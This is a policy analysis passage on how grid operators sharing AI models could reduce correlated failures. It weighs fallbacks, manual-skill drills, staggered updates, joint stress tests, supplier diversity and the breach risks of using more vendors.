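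Fallbacks lower the co-failure rate only when someone knows to use them. Suppose a shared model is unavailable 0.1% of the time and gives wrong but plausible output 0.5% of the time. A flawless fallback would handle every outage, because operators notice outages, but outages are only a sixth of the joint failures. To catch the rest, an operator would have to run the fallback alongside the model and investigate when the two disagree. The main drawback is the extra staff time rather than a loss of accuracy.

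Manual skills also fade. DIGIT lists the loss of workers' skills among the risks in the FSB's final guidance, and Stewart and colleagues worry that reliance on AI could leave people not understanding the system it runs on. The best audit would be a drill in which an operator plans outages without its assistant for one shift every few months, then compares the time taken and the mistakes made. NERC could require these drills in a standard, and a reserve sharing group could make them a condition of membership.

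### Staggered updates

Software companies often release an update to a few users first, so that a fault reaches only those users before someone notices it. Neighbouring operators could agree to stagger their updates in the same way. The closest practice in finance is requiring suppliers to give notice of changes. According to the FSB draft, some large banks put change-notification clauses in their AI contracts, and DORA requires suppliers of important services to report developments that could materially affect those services. Reid and colleagues recommend testing groups of AI agents in stages that gradually increase their exposure, but only within one organisation.

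Suppose five operators install each new version of a model a week apart. If the first operator finds a serious fault within three days, the other four never install that version. If finding the fault takes ten days, two operators have already installed it. If the fault appears only in a severe freeze and the update came out in June, all five have the faulty version by winter, as they would have without the staggered schedule.

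Staggering updates reduces joint failures from new faults that appear quickly, but not from old errors that every version shares. The loss of accuracy is small, since the last operator waits only four weeks for an improvement. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption, because delaying them leaves a known vulnerability open.

An auditor could easily check version records if the vendor keeps accurate records and lets customers hold back an update. Small utilities have little bargaining power to insist on either, but a group of them negotiating together might succeed.

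### Planning and testing for a model's failure

The FSB draft suggests that financial firms explore joint scenario tests with their AI suppliers, and Britain requires designated suppliers to carry out scenario tests. But the FSB reported in 2025 that regulators had no stress-test results to use as indicators of AI-driven correlation.

For the grid, an exercise would need at least two parts, because a model outage and a wrong answer from a model call for different responses. In the first, the organiser announces at the start of a hot afternoon that a common model is unavailable. In the second, the organiser gives every operator the same plausible error without warning, such as an outage summary that omits 600 megawatts of plants, and records who notices, how long it takes and how short of power the region would have been.

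A stress test that uses only ordinary inputs can miss failures that misleading inputs would reveal. When Ross and colleagues gave their three trading models ordinary market commentary, every order the models placed moved the price towards its true value. When the commentary falsely claimed that the displayed value was too high, only 68% of one model's orders did so, 54% of another's and 42% of the third's.

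Adding the loss or error of a model to the contingency list in TPL-001-5.1 would require planners to do some version of this. A joint test in which demand exceeds the forecast in several areas at once would probably achieve more than a new entry on the list. TPL-008-1, the standard for extreme heat and cold, is a precedent for requiring planners to study stressful cases, but it also shows that such standards take a long time to introduce.

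Tests and contingency lists help a region survive when the models err together, without reducing the models' accuracy, but they do not make these shared errors less frequent. Auditors can easily check that a test took place, but it is harder to judge whether it was severe enough, especially if the operators who have to pass it also design it.

### Too few good suppliers

Any proposal that relies on a second model works only if there is a good one to buy. The FSB's 2025 report points out that financial firms usually lack the money and staff to build generative models, so they often have to choose between the leading ones and no generative AI at all. It also warns that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complicated and hard to manage.

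The objection is serious for assistants that read outage reports. Open-weight models help somewhat. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on one public leaderboard had open-source licences. But three of the four companies that made those six were Chinese, which might prevent American utilities from using their models.

This argument is weaker for demand forecasting, where operators such as ERCOT can train conventional models on their own records. Some members of a group could also go without generative AI. An operator that plans its outages without it is slower, but won't make the same mistake as the others if their language model misinterprets a maintenance report. Its neighbours could pay it to keep planning that way.

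A second model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the first. A crude forecast that is usually within 5% of demand is poorly suited to scheduling power plants, but it can still reveal a large error in a better model's forecast.

Rules requiring several suppliers would burden small utilities most, so it would be sensible to apply them first to the large operators whose errors could exhaust a region's reserve. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends fuller safeguards for large and highly connected firms.

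### More suppliers and more points of attack

Security researchers have argued for diversity since well before the current AI models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite a 2003 paper on software monopoly by Geer and colleagues as support for the claim that one exploit can bring down a network of identical machines. One objection is that each additional supplier gives attackers another company to break into.

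Suppose that each supplier independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and that a breach compromises every operator the supplier serves.

| Chance in a year | Five operators, one supplier | Five operators, five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operator compromised | 2% | 9.6% |
| Two or more compromised | 2% | 0.4% |
| All five compromised | 2% | Almost never |

On average, one operator is compromised every ten years in both cases, but with five suppliers the breaches are more frequent and smaller. This is better if the region can cope with one compromised operator, but worse if a single breach is more than it can handle, for instance because operators share data and an attacker who gets into one network can move on to the others. Smaller suppliers may also have weaker security, which would make all the figures in the last column worse.

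The objection is stronger against rules that make each operator run several tools than against rules that spread single tools across operators. In the table, each operator has only one supplier, so its own exposure doesn't change. An operator that must run two suppliers' tools, each with access to its data, has a 4% chance of a breach instead of 2%. Conventional software or a manual procedure avoids most of that extra risk, because it needs no new connection to an outside company.
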